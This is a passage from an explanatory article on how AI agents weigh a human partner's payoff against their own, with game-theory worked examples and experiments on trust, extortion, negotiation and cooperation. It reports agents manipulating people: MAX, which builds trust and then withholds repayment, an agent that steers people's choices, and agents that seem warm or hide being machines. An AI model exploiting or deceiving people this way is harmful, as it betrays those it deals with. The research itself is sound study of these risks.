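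SARL did worse against the best-for-partner benchmark. Shapira and Azaria didn't test an agent with w = 0 in this game, but the route planner shows that people could have got at least 0.86. An agent that maximized only the human's payoff would have done all the cleaning while the human rested, which by symmetry would be worth about 1.1 to the human. SARL's partners therefore got between 0.22 and roughly 0.5 less than they could have.

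The human's share of the joint gain depends almost entirely on the disagreement point. If, without cooperation, the agent would sit still and the human would clean alone, the agent would score 1.11 and the human 0.11. Compared with those scores, SARL improved its own score by 0.08 and the human's by 0.53, so the human got 87% of the gain. If instead both players could have declined the game and kept their 50 points, SARL gained 0.69 and the human 0.14, so the human got 17%.

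The 87% looks generous only because the starting point already allows the agent to leave all the work to the human. People in the experiment had no way to decline, and they lost a point for every turn they waited. The 17% seems the better guide for products, because people could decline to use a household robot.

### What the experiments leave open

Each person played only once, so they could react to the agent within the game but couldn't return with a plan based on what they had learned. A driver who meets SARL every morning might learn that it nearly always gives way, and then stop slowing down for it. The human model and the accuracy figure used to set w would then both be out of date.

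Both games also give the agent the human's payoff function. SARL can't run without it, a limitation that Shapira and Azaria leave to future work, suggesting inverse reinforcement learning as one way to address it. Estimating the payoffs would introduce errors that the formula doesn't account for. If the agent misjudged what its partner wanted, a low w would make it put more weight on the wrong goal.

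To check that 1 − ρ/μ is the best weight, researchers would have to test weights on either side of it with people. This simple experiment is the most useful one still missing. The road game tested three weights on people, and the cleaning game compared SARL only with the fully selfish learner. A weight of w = 0.3 or w = 0.9 might have earned the agent more in the cleaning game.

No published study seems to have repeated either experiment. Researchers who test similar agents also often use only a few weights. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) trained agents at SVO angles of 0° and 45°, which correspond to w = 1 and w = 0.5. In training, the prosocial agents learned the cooperative strategy of collecting only matching coins, but the selfish agents never did. This supports giving the partner some weight, but it can't show how much is best.

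### Alternatives to a fixed weight

Azaria lists weighting as one of seven possible designs for agents that deal with people. In another, the agent serves its own payoff for a while, then the human's, and signals each change with something like a gesture. Azaria expects people to take advantage of their own turn and accept the agent's turn in exchange.

Alternation would let two parties take turns getting the 10 units that they couldn't share without waste. An agent with a fixed weight other than 0.5 would never take turns. But the person has to meet the agent often enough to get their turn, and a commercial operator could save the agent's turns for the decisions with the most money at stake. Azaria adds that even during the human's turn, the agent should keep some weight on its own payoff so it doesn't accept a huge loss.

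Another design is an agent that never adapts. People stay off railway tracks because they know a train can't swerve, and they would similarly learn to work around a predictable agent. Azaria considers this design unacceptable for something like a self-driving car, which might hit a person who made a mistake. The design also leaves all the adjusting to the human.

The remaining designs improve the human model or make the agent rely on it less. The simplest adds randomness to the model's predictions, so the agent stops assuming that the human will do exactly what benefits the agent. A more complex model represents the person's goals at one level and turns them into actions at another, which lets it predict how the same person would behave with different goals.

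Azaria also suggests training several human models and assuming that the person will do whatever is worst for the agent. In the cleaning game, the worst case is a human who never moves, and the agent's best response is to clean everything itself. An extremely cautious agent could therefore end up serving its partner, and a lazy partner could exploit it, even though it gives no weight to the partner's payoff. Azaria suggests that the agent could instead assume an average or median response when past interactions show that the two sides' interests are close.

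The last proposal is to retrain the human model on how people respond to the finished agent, adjust the agent, and repeat. If a self-driving car stops whenever it predicts that someone will cross a motorway, people may start to cross there, and children may pretend to cross for fun. Retraining would detect this change, which a fixed model would miss. Azaria warns that the agent and the people it deals with could also make each other more selfish, and recommends combining retraining with a design that counts the human's payoff. Retraining could also help an agent learn, with increasing precision, how much selfishness people tolerate.

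A later negotiation experiment suggests that training an agent with a better practice partner can have some of the same effect as giving weight to the human's payoff. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained six chat agents to divide books, hats and balls with a person. Each side could earn up to 10 points, and both got 0 if they failed to agree. Three agents maximised their own points, and three used Fehr and Schmidt's inequality penalties. Within each group, the agents practised against different partners. About 100 people negotiated with each agent.

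A selfish agent trained against an imitation of ordinary human negotiators failed to reach a deal 20% of the time. The imitation was too agreeable, because about 80% of the human conversations it had learned from ended in a deal. A selfish agent trained against a tough, selfish partner failed only 10% of the time. This second agent's human partners averaged 6.18 points, compared with 4.70 for the first agent's partners and between 5.59 and 5.87 for the fairness-minded agents' partners. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly.

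The first selfish agent relied on a human model that overstated how profitable selfishness was, which is the fault SARL was meant to correct. Chawla and colleagues reduced that fault by changing the practice partner, while leaving w at 1. But the agent had learned to compromise in a game where its partner could refuse a deal and leave it with nothing. It would not have that reason to compromise with someone who couldn't refuse.

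## How partners respond to a generous agent, and weights that depend on their conduct

People who learn how an agent behaves can choose their own moves accordingly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a human who cares only about their own payoff always defects. If w is below 0.8, the agent still cooperates, so it gets 0 and the human gets 5. If w is above 0.8, the agent defects too, and each gets 1. No fixed weight produces mutual cooperation, which would give them 3 each.

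The human has no complaint about getting 5, and the total of 5 is better than the 2 from mutual defection. But an operator whose agent keeps getting 0 will probably raise w or withdraw the product. A weight that invites people to exploit the agent may therefore not last long enough to protect them. (The worked examples in this section are original arithmetic, except where a source is named.)

### When both sides give weight to each other

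If the human also maximises a blended objective, mutual cooperation is stable when both players' self-weights are 0.6 or less. A more generous agent can't make up for a human whose self-weight is too high. With w = 0.3 for the agent and 0.7 for the human, the human still defects, because defecting yields 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and cooperating yields 3.

This 0.6 matches the value from Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level in the first section. The level is a player's gain from abandoning the best joint outcome, divided by the resulting loss in social welfare. Here the gain is 2 and social welfare falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2. A level of α converts to a self-weight of (1 + α)/(1 + 2α), which is 0.6 when α = 2.

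The required weight depends on the game. In a public goods game, each player can put money into a pot, which grows by a factor of c before the players split it equally. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level with n players is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). If c is 1.5, two players will contribute with a self-weight of up to 0.75, but ten players need 0.61 or less, because each contributor gets back a smaller share. For some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons in which users deplete a shared resource, the level is infinite, so no self-weight above 0.5 is low enough.

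All of this requires the human to care about the agent's payoff, which a designer can't arrange. But a contract can have the same effect on a selfish human. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies players who agree to give each other part of their rewards, and calculates the "self-interest level", the largest share they can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. If both players keep 60% in the game above, a human who defects on a cooperator keeps only 3 of the 5, no more than they would get by cooperating.

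Players can sometimes keep more of their rewards by directing transfers to particular players than by sharing equally with everyone. In one three-player dilemma, they can keep 3/4 instead of 3/5. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the method to games that unfold over many moves, where an exact calculation is impractical. The researchers first train agents selfishly, then gradually increase the share of rewards the agents exchange until they cooperate.

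An agent could also offer a share of its earnings without asking for anything in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would have to give the human 2 of its 3 units to make cooperation worth 5 to them. That would leave the agent with 1, the same as it gets from mutual defection.

### When altruism makes congestion worse

When many people are involved, an agent's generosity can even reduce social welfare. Suppose 1,000 self-driving cars and 1,000 human drivers cross a river each morning. All of them can use a bridge, where the trip takes 20 minutes for every 1,000 cars on it. The self-driving cars can instead use a detour that always takes 39 minutes, and the human drivers can use a side road that always takes 21.

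If every car minimises its own travel time, all the self-driving cars and 50 of the human drivers use the bridge. The bridge then takes 21 minutes, the same as the side road, so no car would save time by switching.

Now suppose the self-driving cars give everyone's minutes equal weight (w = 0.5). With 1,000 cars already on the bridge, one more would spend 20 minutes crossing and add a total of 20 minutes to the others' trips. The detour takes 39 minutes, which is less than the combined 40, so the self-driving cars choose it. But human drivers fill the space this leaves, and the bridge ends up almost as crowded as before.

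| Who is altruistic | Self-driving cars' average trip (minutes) | Human drivers' average trip (minutes) | Overall average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Self-driving cars only | 39 | 20 | 29.5 |
| Everybody | 20 | 21 | 20.5 |

Each passenger in a self-driving car loses 18 minutes to save each human driver one minute. A more selfish setting of w = 0.6 would avoid this by keeping the cars on the bridge, and every trip would take 21 minutes.

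Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculates how much altruistic cars can increase total delay on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delays rise linearly with traffic, total delay can be up to 50% higher than when every car is selfish, with the largest increase when exactly half the cars are altruistic. When 10% are altruistic, the increase is at most 10%. If delays rise with the fourth power of traffic, total delay can reach three times the selfish total.

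The harm in the example occurs because the two groups can use different roads. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that on the same kind of network, adding altruistic cars never increases the total delay if every driver can use every route. In the example, letting the self-driving cars use the side road would cut the overall average to 20.5 minutes without any altruism from the humans.

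*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* also shows that altruism improves the worst case in simple games where each player picks a single resource, such as one road, and delay rises linearly with use. With only selfish players, the total delay can be up to 1.33 times the best possible. If half the players are completely altruistic, the limit falls to 1.2. A designer of a route adviser therefore needs to know which roads other drivers can switch to, as well as how much weight to give their time.

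### Agents that learn

A generous agent has better prospects in a Stag Hunt, where a selfish partner has a reason to cooperate if they expect cooperation. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, while anyone who hunts a hare gets 3 and anyone who hunts a stag alone gets 0. The selfishness level of this game is 0 because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium. But hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium, and cautious players can get stuck in it.

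A selfish player hunts the stag only if the other player is at least 75% likely to join. For an agent with self-weight w, the required probability is 3w/4, so an agent with w = 0.5 needs only 37.5%. Two selfish players who each start out thinking the other is 50% likely to hunt the stag will both hunt hares. An agent with w = 0.5 and the same starting belief will hunt the stag, and a human who keeps seeing this will eventually join in for their own benefit.

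*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) found this effect in agents that learn by trial and error. Making just one agent give weight to its partners' rewards made good group outcomes more likely and could raise that agent's own long-run payoff. The result also held in more complex games, including some where the agents learned from raw images. In such games, an agent should behave in much the same way whether its reasons for weighing its partners' payoffs are instrumental or intrinsic.

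Greater concern for the group can lower the group's earnings, even when every agent shares that concern. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, trained agents on mixes of their own rewards, their team's and everyone's. A population earned over 30% more when its agents partly pursued personal or smaller-group goals than when they all pursued the shared goal.

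One possible reason is that shared rewards make it unclear who should do what. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that when all agents have the same preferences, one or more of them often stop doing their own task and take on the work that benefits the group, even when the rest of the group changes completely. The river-cleaning game in an earlier section showed the same division of labour. Groups whose members had different SVO angles learned behaviour that worked in a wider range of situations.

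None of these results solves the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a repeated game players can reward cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs of learners in a repeated game where each player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 2. Each learner based its next move on the previous round and repeatedly tried small changes to its strategy. A selfish learner kept a change if it raised its own payoff. Pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs, and most ended up always defecting.

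Under the alternative rule from the first section, a learner usually tries to raise the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are close and to narrow the gap when they aren't. When one learner used this rule and the other was selfish, most pairs ended up cooperating, even if both had started out always defecting. At that starting point the payoffs are equal, so the learner using the rule tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. Trying to narrow the gap then keeps it from cooperating unconditionally. It learns to cooperate more after its partner has cooperated, which gives the selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

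McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with more successful rules spreading through a population. Selfish learning won if the researchers compared payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps, but after about 60 steps the alternative rule could take over from a starting share of one in a thousand. Selfish learning is therefore unstable when players have enough time to learn, though it can survive in some games where two selfish learners reach a high total payoff, even if they divide it unfairly.

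The alternative rule needs both parts. A learner that maximizes only the total has w = 0.5, and it usually ended up cooperating unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. A learner that pursues only equality got equal but low payoffs. The gap rule protects the learner partly through spite. When the learner is behind, it will accept a lower payoff if its partner's falls by more, which is unattractive in an agent that deals with people. The partners in these simulations were also programs that kept adjusting over many steps, whereas a person might leave instead.

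### People who take advantage

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) tested whether people treat a cooperative machine as well as a cooperative person. The study recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from an earlier American study. Each participant played one game for real money with either a human or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

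In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then split the points evenly, for 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has trusted them, so fear of being cheated can't explain a selfish choice.

| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI agent |
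|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI than with humans in both games, although 83% of American second players in the Trust game had expected the AI to cooperate. The differences in Japan were not statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans felt bad about exploiting humans but reported little guilt about exploiting the AI.

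Second players in Japan and the United States treated the AI differently enough to matter to a designer. An agent that trusts the second player needs them to cooperate at least 43% of the time to earn more than the safe 30 points. At the rates in the table, it would average 39 points in Japan and 24 in the United States. However, the two countries' data come from different times, and people in Japan may still sometimes treat machines worse, since a somewhat smaller share cooperated with the AI than with a human in the Trust game.

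Even a little concern for the human would keep the agent trusting Americans. At a cooperation rate of 34%, any agent with w below about 0.91 prefers to trust, because it gives some weight to the 100 points a person gets by exploiting it.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. Their review describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people learned they were playing with bots. Hiding that an agent is a machine might therefore earn it better treatment, but would deceive the people it deals with.

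Self-driving cars are a common example of machines that people might exploit. Karpus and colleagues illustrate the Prisoner's Dilemma with two cars that meet where a broken-down lorry has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they can pass safely, but a driver who expects the other car to slow down can push through. The researchers did not test this scenario on a road.

A higher self-weight wouldn't solve this problem if a crash is bad enough for the car. Suppose stopping delays the car's passengers by 5 seconds, while hitting a pedestrian would cost the operator millions. Even a car with w = 1 stops for a pedestrian who steps out, so anyone who knows this can take priority by doing so. The weight matters when the pedestrian is still waiting at the kerb. If stopping would save them 20 seconds, the car stops for them when w is below 0.8. Raising w to discourage people from stepping out would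 therefore mainly disadvantage those who wait at the kerb.

Generous agents can also harm the people they help by weakening their reasons to make an effort. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A helper who cares about someone wants them to make an effort but will help even if they don't, and the person knows it.

Suppose a student can do their homework with a little help from a tutoring agent, which gives the student a payoff of 6 and lowers the agent's payoff by 1. If the student does nothing, the agent can either do all the work, which gives the student 7 and lowers the agent's payoff by 4, or refuse, which leaves the student with 2. An agent with w = 0.5 does all the work, so the student does nothing. An agent with w = 0.6 refuses, so the student does the homework.

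The combined payoff is 3 with the first agent and 5 with the second. A designer who cares equally about both sides should therefore build an agent that cares slightly less about the student than the designer does. The agent gets all of the gain, since the student's payoff falls from 7 to 6. These numbers leave out anything the student would learn by doing the work, and if that were counted, both sides could gain.

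An agent's generosity may be worthwhile even if some people exploit it, provided the agent influences many others. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small share of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation in a whole population. Whether it is enough depends on how people adapt, for example how strongly they tend to copy whoever is doing best. Agents that direct their cooperation to people with good reputations can also spread cooperation widely. But such models treat people as simple imitators, and an operator would still have to bear the agents' losses while other people got most of the benefit.

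### Weights that follow the partner's kindness

An agent could instead give more weight to people who treat it well. In 1998 the economist David Levine proposed a model in which each player has an altruism coefficient, a, between −1 and 1. Written for an agent, the objective is

U = u_A + [(a_A + λ · a_H)/(1 + λ)] · u_H

where a_A and a_H are the agent's and the human's coefficients, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the human's kindness affects the agent's. If λ is 0, the weight is fixed. If λ is 1, the agent weights the human's payoff by the average of the two coefficients. Writing r for the fraction in square brackets, the self-weight is 1/(1 + r) as long as r isn't negative. A spiteful enough partner makes r negative, and the agent will then pay to harm them.

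In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent cooperates with a cooperator if r is above 2/3 and with a defector if r is above 1/4. Suppose λ is 1 and the human is selfish, with a coefficient of 0. The agent will stop cooperating with this person only if its own coefficient is below 0.5. An agent with a coefficient that low will cooperate with a cooperator only if that person's coefficient is above 0.83. The model responds to kindness, but too weakly in this game to separate selfish people from moderately kind ones.

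Baumann proposes a more direct rule. The agent maximises u_A + α · u_H, and sets α to its estimate of the weight that the partner gives to the agent's payoff, plus a small margin to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. With a margin of 0.1, a selfish human faces an agent with w = 0.91, which defects. Two agents that follow the rule and read each other correctly would raise α step by step until both cooperated fully at α = 1, or w = 0.5. Baumann argues that such a rule could achieve partial cooperation where full cooperation isn't possible, but leaves testing it to future work.

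Changing the weight gradually is a problem in this Prisoner's Dilemma because, as α rises from 0 to 1, it passes through the range from 1/4 to 2/3, where the agent defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors. A human who has just begun to win the agent's trust would get 0 for cooperating and might reasonably conclude that the agent is hostile. The agent could avoid this by jumping from a high self-weight to a low one once it has enough evidence, but then a single action can greatly change how it treats someone.

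The estimate can also be wrong. Baumann suggests that the agent start with a probability for each possible degree of cooperativeness and update it after each action. Suppose the agent believes that 80% of people are kind and cooperate 90% of the time, while the rest are selfish and cooperate 10% of the time. If a kind person presses the wrong button in the first round, the agent's estimate that they are kind drops from 80% to 31%. If they had cooperated twice before the mistake, the estimate would be 97%. A mistake therefore lowers the estimate most for newcomers, who are also the people most likely to make one.

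In Baumann's other method, the agent infers the partner's cooperativeness from its own recent rewards. This works even if the agent can't see what the partner did, but the agent can mistake bad luck for a lack of cooperation. For example, an agent that loses money because of a traffic jam would start treating its driver worse.

Baumann warns that an agent may mistake cooperation for defection, or the reverse, if it misunderstands the situation or how the partner sees it. When both sides face the same situation and can see everything, he suggests that the agent predict the partner's actions from its own. This works poorly with people who know less than the agent. A driver who ignores a recommendation may be confused or have a sick child in the car, and an agent that treats this as selfishness will give the driver's payoff less weight when the driver needs help.

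### Reciprocity and limited punishment

An agent can also respond to actions without estimating anyone's character. Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they can keep taking turns defecting forever. Each then averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

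Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2016), in *The Game of Reciprocation Habits*, doubt that people would keep this up indefinitely. In their model, reactions are usually only partial:

action = (1 − r) · own kindness + r · partner's last action

Here r is the strength of the reaction. Tit-for-tat has r = 1 and a kindness of 1. If both players have a kindness of 1 and r = 0.5, the effect of a mistake halves with each reply and soon disappears.

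Partial reactions let a selfish partner receive more than they give. If the human has a kindness of 0 and both sides have r = 0.5, the agent ends up giving 0.67 per round and receiving 0.33. Polevoy and colleagues show that the kinder player in this model should react either fully or not at all. If the partner returns more of each unit than the kinder player loses by giving it, the kinder player does best by staying kind whatever the partner does. If the partner returns less, full copying is best. An agent's best response to a stingy human therefore depends on how much it loses by helping. Software that loses almost nothing by answering one more question may do better with unconditional kindness.

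The agent could also forgive some defections at random. Baumann notes that forgiving versions of tit-for-tat can do better than the strict one because they stop a single defection from escalating. But if the agent forgives too often, a selfish human gains by defecting. In a long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this happens once it forgives more than a third of defections.

Under limited punishment, the agent responds to a defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds, rather than leaving the length of the punishment to chance. It ignores what the human does during those rounds and then cooperates again. It could do this by switching its weight from w = 0.5 to w = 0.9 during the punishment. A human gains 2 by defecting once and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round of punishment isn't quite enough to deter them if the game might end first, but two rounds are enough if the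 chance of another round is always at least 62%.

The length of the punishment matters most when the defection was a mistake. Suppose each round has a 96% chance of being followed by another, as in the route experiment. The human loses just under 4 units on average from a two-round punishment. If the agent never cooperates again, they lose 48 on average, because they can expect 24 more rounds at 1 unit instead of 3. The long punishment deters a selfish human no better than the short one, since both already make defection unprofitable.

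Even a short punishment can lead to more defection if the human doesn't know what it is for. A person who pressed the wrong button without noticing sees the agent defect twice for no apparent reason, and may retaliate after the agent has resumed cooperating. The agent would then punish them again. Telling people what triggered the punishment and when it will end would help, and would let them correct the agent if it had misread their action.

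A person who keeps cooperating during a mistaken punishment gets 0 each round, less than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. If the agent can decline to play instead of defecting, it can stop cooperating without pushing the person below the disagreement point.

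## Testing weighted and selfish agents with people

An experiment can show that people like an agent or cooperate with it without showing whether it exploits them. To find that out, researchers have to record both sides' payoffs and compare the person's payoff with a benchmark. A group with no agent provides the baseline, and a group whose agent serves only the person provides the best-for-partner benchmark. SAP's route experiment had both groups, which made it possible to judge whether a 64.8-minute trip was good or bad for the driver.

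People also need to meet the same agent repeatedly, because an agent can treat someone well until they trust it. And some of them need a way to leave. A person who can leave may get good treatment even from an agent with w = 1, so researchers who want to credit the weight would have to test selfish and weighted agents both on people who can leave and on people who can't. (Benchmarks and thresholds in this section are original arithmetic, except where a source is named.)

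### A selfish agent that builds trust

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents to play a ten-round trust game. In each round a person, the investor, received 20 units and decided how many to give the agent. The experimenter tripled what the investor gave, and the agent returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Each unit was worth one cent to the investor.

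An investor who never hands anything over ends the game with 200 units, the no-agent baseline. An investor who always hands all 20 units to an agent that returns everything ends with 600.

The researchers first had 232 people play with a partner that returned random amounts. They used these games to train a neural network to predict each person's next investment from the game so far. The network had only three memory units, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues. The researchers then trained two agents against it, one called MAX to earn as much as possible for itself and one called FAIR to make the two sides' total earnings equal. In the real games, the network tracked each person's choices, which let the agent adapt to that person.

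MAX played with 209 people and FAIR with 155. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random partner, while FAIR left the smallest gap between the two sides' earnings. MAX repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested only 4 units in an early round, MAX would return as many as 9 of the 12 units it received, to encourage a larger investment next time.

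Both agents used the same human model and the same kind of training, so the difference in how they treated people came from their objectives. But a modest partner weight would not have changed the last round, because the agent has no more investments to encourage. It is only dividing a sum of money, and any agent with w above 0.5 keeps it all.

FAIR's objective also has a weakness. If the investor hands over 5 units and gets nothing back, both sides end the round with 15, but the investor would have had 20 by keeping the money. When people invested 10 units, FAIR returned about 30% of the tripled amount, so each side ended with about 20 and the investor gained nothing by investing. An equal split benefits the investor only when they invest more than 10. People did invest more with FAIR over the game, which it encouraged with high early repayments.

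These results suggest that selfishness does not generally reduce an agent's own earnings. SARL earned more than selfish agents partly because its human model was unreliable, whereas MAX had a model good enough to exploit. The model also mattered in a second experiment, in which people repeatedly chose between two squares and an agent decided in advance which choices would earn a reward. The agent had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, yet it got 157 people to choose its preferred square 70% of the time by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it. In simulations against the model of human players, this agent reached 76%. An agent that had trained against a standard learning algorithm instead reached only 58%.

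The 25-reward rule also shows why regulating what an agent offers isn't enough. The two squares were equally generous in nominal terms, but people found one far better than the other.

### People who retaliate

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can take a larger share without making an explicit demand. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that some simple strategies, which they called extortionate, never earn less than their opponent. Such a program cooperates just often enough that the other player earns most by always cooperating, but it cooperates less often than that player does.

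Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, which were strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, mildly generous or strongly generous. The strongly extortionate program never cooperated after the student defected, and cooperated only 54% to 69% of the time after the student cooperated. The strongly generous program always cooperated after the student cooperated. It also cooperated after 18% of the student's defections, or 36% if it had defected as well.

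Both extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but less than the generous programs. Overall, generosity raised a program's earnings by more than 18%. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with generous programs and 34.2% with extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated.

The strongly extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents a round. Its student opponents took home an average of €17.65, including €10 for showing up, so they earned about 12.8 cents a round. The strongly generous program averaged 23.7 cents a round, and its opponents averaged about 28. These earnings are consistent with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which have the same proportions as the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used in earlier sections.

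A student who always cooperated with the strongly extortionate program could have expected to earn about 19 cents a round, while the program would have earned about 37. The average student cooperated less often, which lowered the student's earnings by around 6 cents a round and the program's by around 18.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the students said that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. The researchers considered whether students simply hadn't learned that cooperation earned them more, but noted that the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. However, the programs also differed in a way unrelated to fairness. After both sides had defected, the generous programs sometimes cooperated first, but the extortionate program never did. Students facing it had to cooperate first and accept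 a payoff of 0 for that round, which made the benefit of cooperation harder to discover.

Retaliating didn't help the students who did it, whatever their motive. The program followed fixed rules, so it couldn't respond by improving its behaviour, and the students ended with less than half of what the strongly generous program's partners got. Retaliation could protect later partners if a designer compared the programs' earnings and chose a generous one. The instructions didn't say whether the opponent was a person or a computer, so the experiment can't show how strongly people retaliate against an opponent they know is a machine.

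Experiments in which people play each other show when this kind of protection fails. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave one player more power than the others, including, in one treatment, the ability to replace a partner. In that treatment, 13 powerful players behaved extortionately and 16 did not. The extortionate players earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other powerful players and their partners both earned 22.1. The extorted partners still cooperated in 59.2% of rounds, compared with 37.1% for the extortionate players. Because the powerful players chose how to behave, the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result is consistent with people putting up with worse treatment when the other side can easily replace them.

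Retaliation also fails when the stronger player is rewarded for coming out ahead. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could earn a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in a treatment without the bonus, and earned more only once the bonus was added. An AI agent trained to beat its partner's score would have the same reason to ignore retaliation.

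*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort one another. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, so that the partner's best response was to go along with it. In other games, the attempts destroyed cooperation. Willingness to retaliate therefore protects people better in some games than in others, and a designer can't assume it will be enough.

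### People who can refuse a deal

In the negotiation experiment by Chawla and colleagues, people could refuse a deal, which is simpler than retaliating over 60 rounds. The table shows the results for all six agents. The fairness-minded agents lost 0.75 points of reward for each point of difference between the two sides' scores, whichever side scored higher.

| Agent's objective | Practice partner | Human's points | Agent's points | Negotiations without a deal |
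|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-minded | Imitation of people | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5% |
| Fairness-minded | Fairness-minded agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6% |
| Fairness-minded | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5% |
| Selfish | Imitation of people | 4.70 | 5.58 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fairness-minded agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 10% |

In training, both sides got 0 if a negotiation reached 20 messages without a deal, which happened more often with a selfish practice partner. In negotiations with people that ended in a deal, the selfish agent that had practised against such a partner averaged 6.54 points, and the person averaged 6.85. The selfish agent that had practised against the imitation of people averaged 6.96, and the person 5.86. The two sides valued the books, hats and balls differently, so a good deal could give each more of what they wanted.

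Chawla and colleagues conclude that the last agent in the table outperformed the others. Its advantage is large over the other two selfish agents but small over the fairness-minded ones. Its partners scored 0.31 points more than those of the best fairness-minded agent, but each average has a standard error of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

People's scores depended less on the agent's practice partner when the agent was fairness-minded. People who negotiated with a fairness-minded agent averaged between 5.59 and 5.87 points across practice partners, while those who negotiated with a selfish agent averaged between 4.59 and 6.18. A developer who trains a selfish agent therefore relies on having chosen the right practice partner, because a poor choice lowers the scores of the people who negotiate with the agent.

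### People who choose their partner

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* let some participants choose, after playing with an agent, whether to play the next round alone. The game, Coins, takes place in a small room where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. An agent that maximises a blended objective takes a coin of the other player's colour only if w is above 2/3, so the study's prosocial agents, with w = 0.5, have a reason to leave those coins.

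The researchers tested four agents, two selfish and two prosocial. To make one of each kind less competent, they replaced half of its moves with random ones. In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds and earned 10 cents a point. On a five-point scale starting at 0, they rated the prosocial agents' warmth at 2.52 on average and the selfish agents' at 0.75. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Between the selfish agents, they preferred the less competent one, perhaps because it took fewer of their coins.

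A second study, with 99 people, found much the same pattern after the researchers added 2 points to each reward so that nobody could lose points. The third study kept these payoffs and gave 301 people the choice to play alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of staying with the agent by 2.1, which would raise a 50% chance of staying to 68%. Perceived warmth predicted the choice better than the person's own score did.

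An agent with a low self-weight can therefore keep partners that a selfish one would lose. But if people judge agents by warmth, an agent could also keep partners by seeming warm while leaving them with a lower payoff. The design may have exaggerated this danger. The screen showed only the three most recent coin pick-ups and no running total, so people had to guess how well they were doing.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment, did show the scores. Each of 287 people worked with two out of five agents to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. The goal was a high team score, and only 5 or 15 targets could be present at a time. The most self-centred agent ignored which target the person was heading for. Another, called Omit, planned the same way but skipped any target the person was already going to catch.

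| Agent | How it behaved | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignored the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoided the person's targets | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stayed in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Also paused between targets | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Also went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

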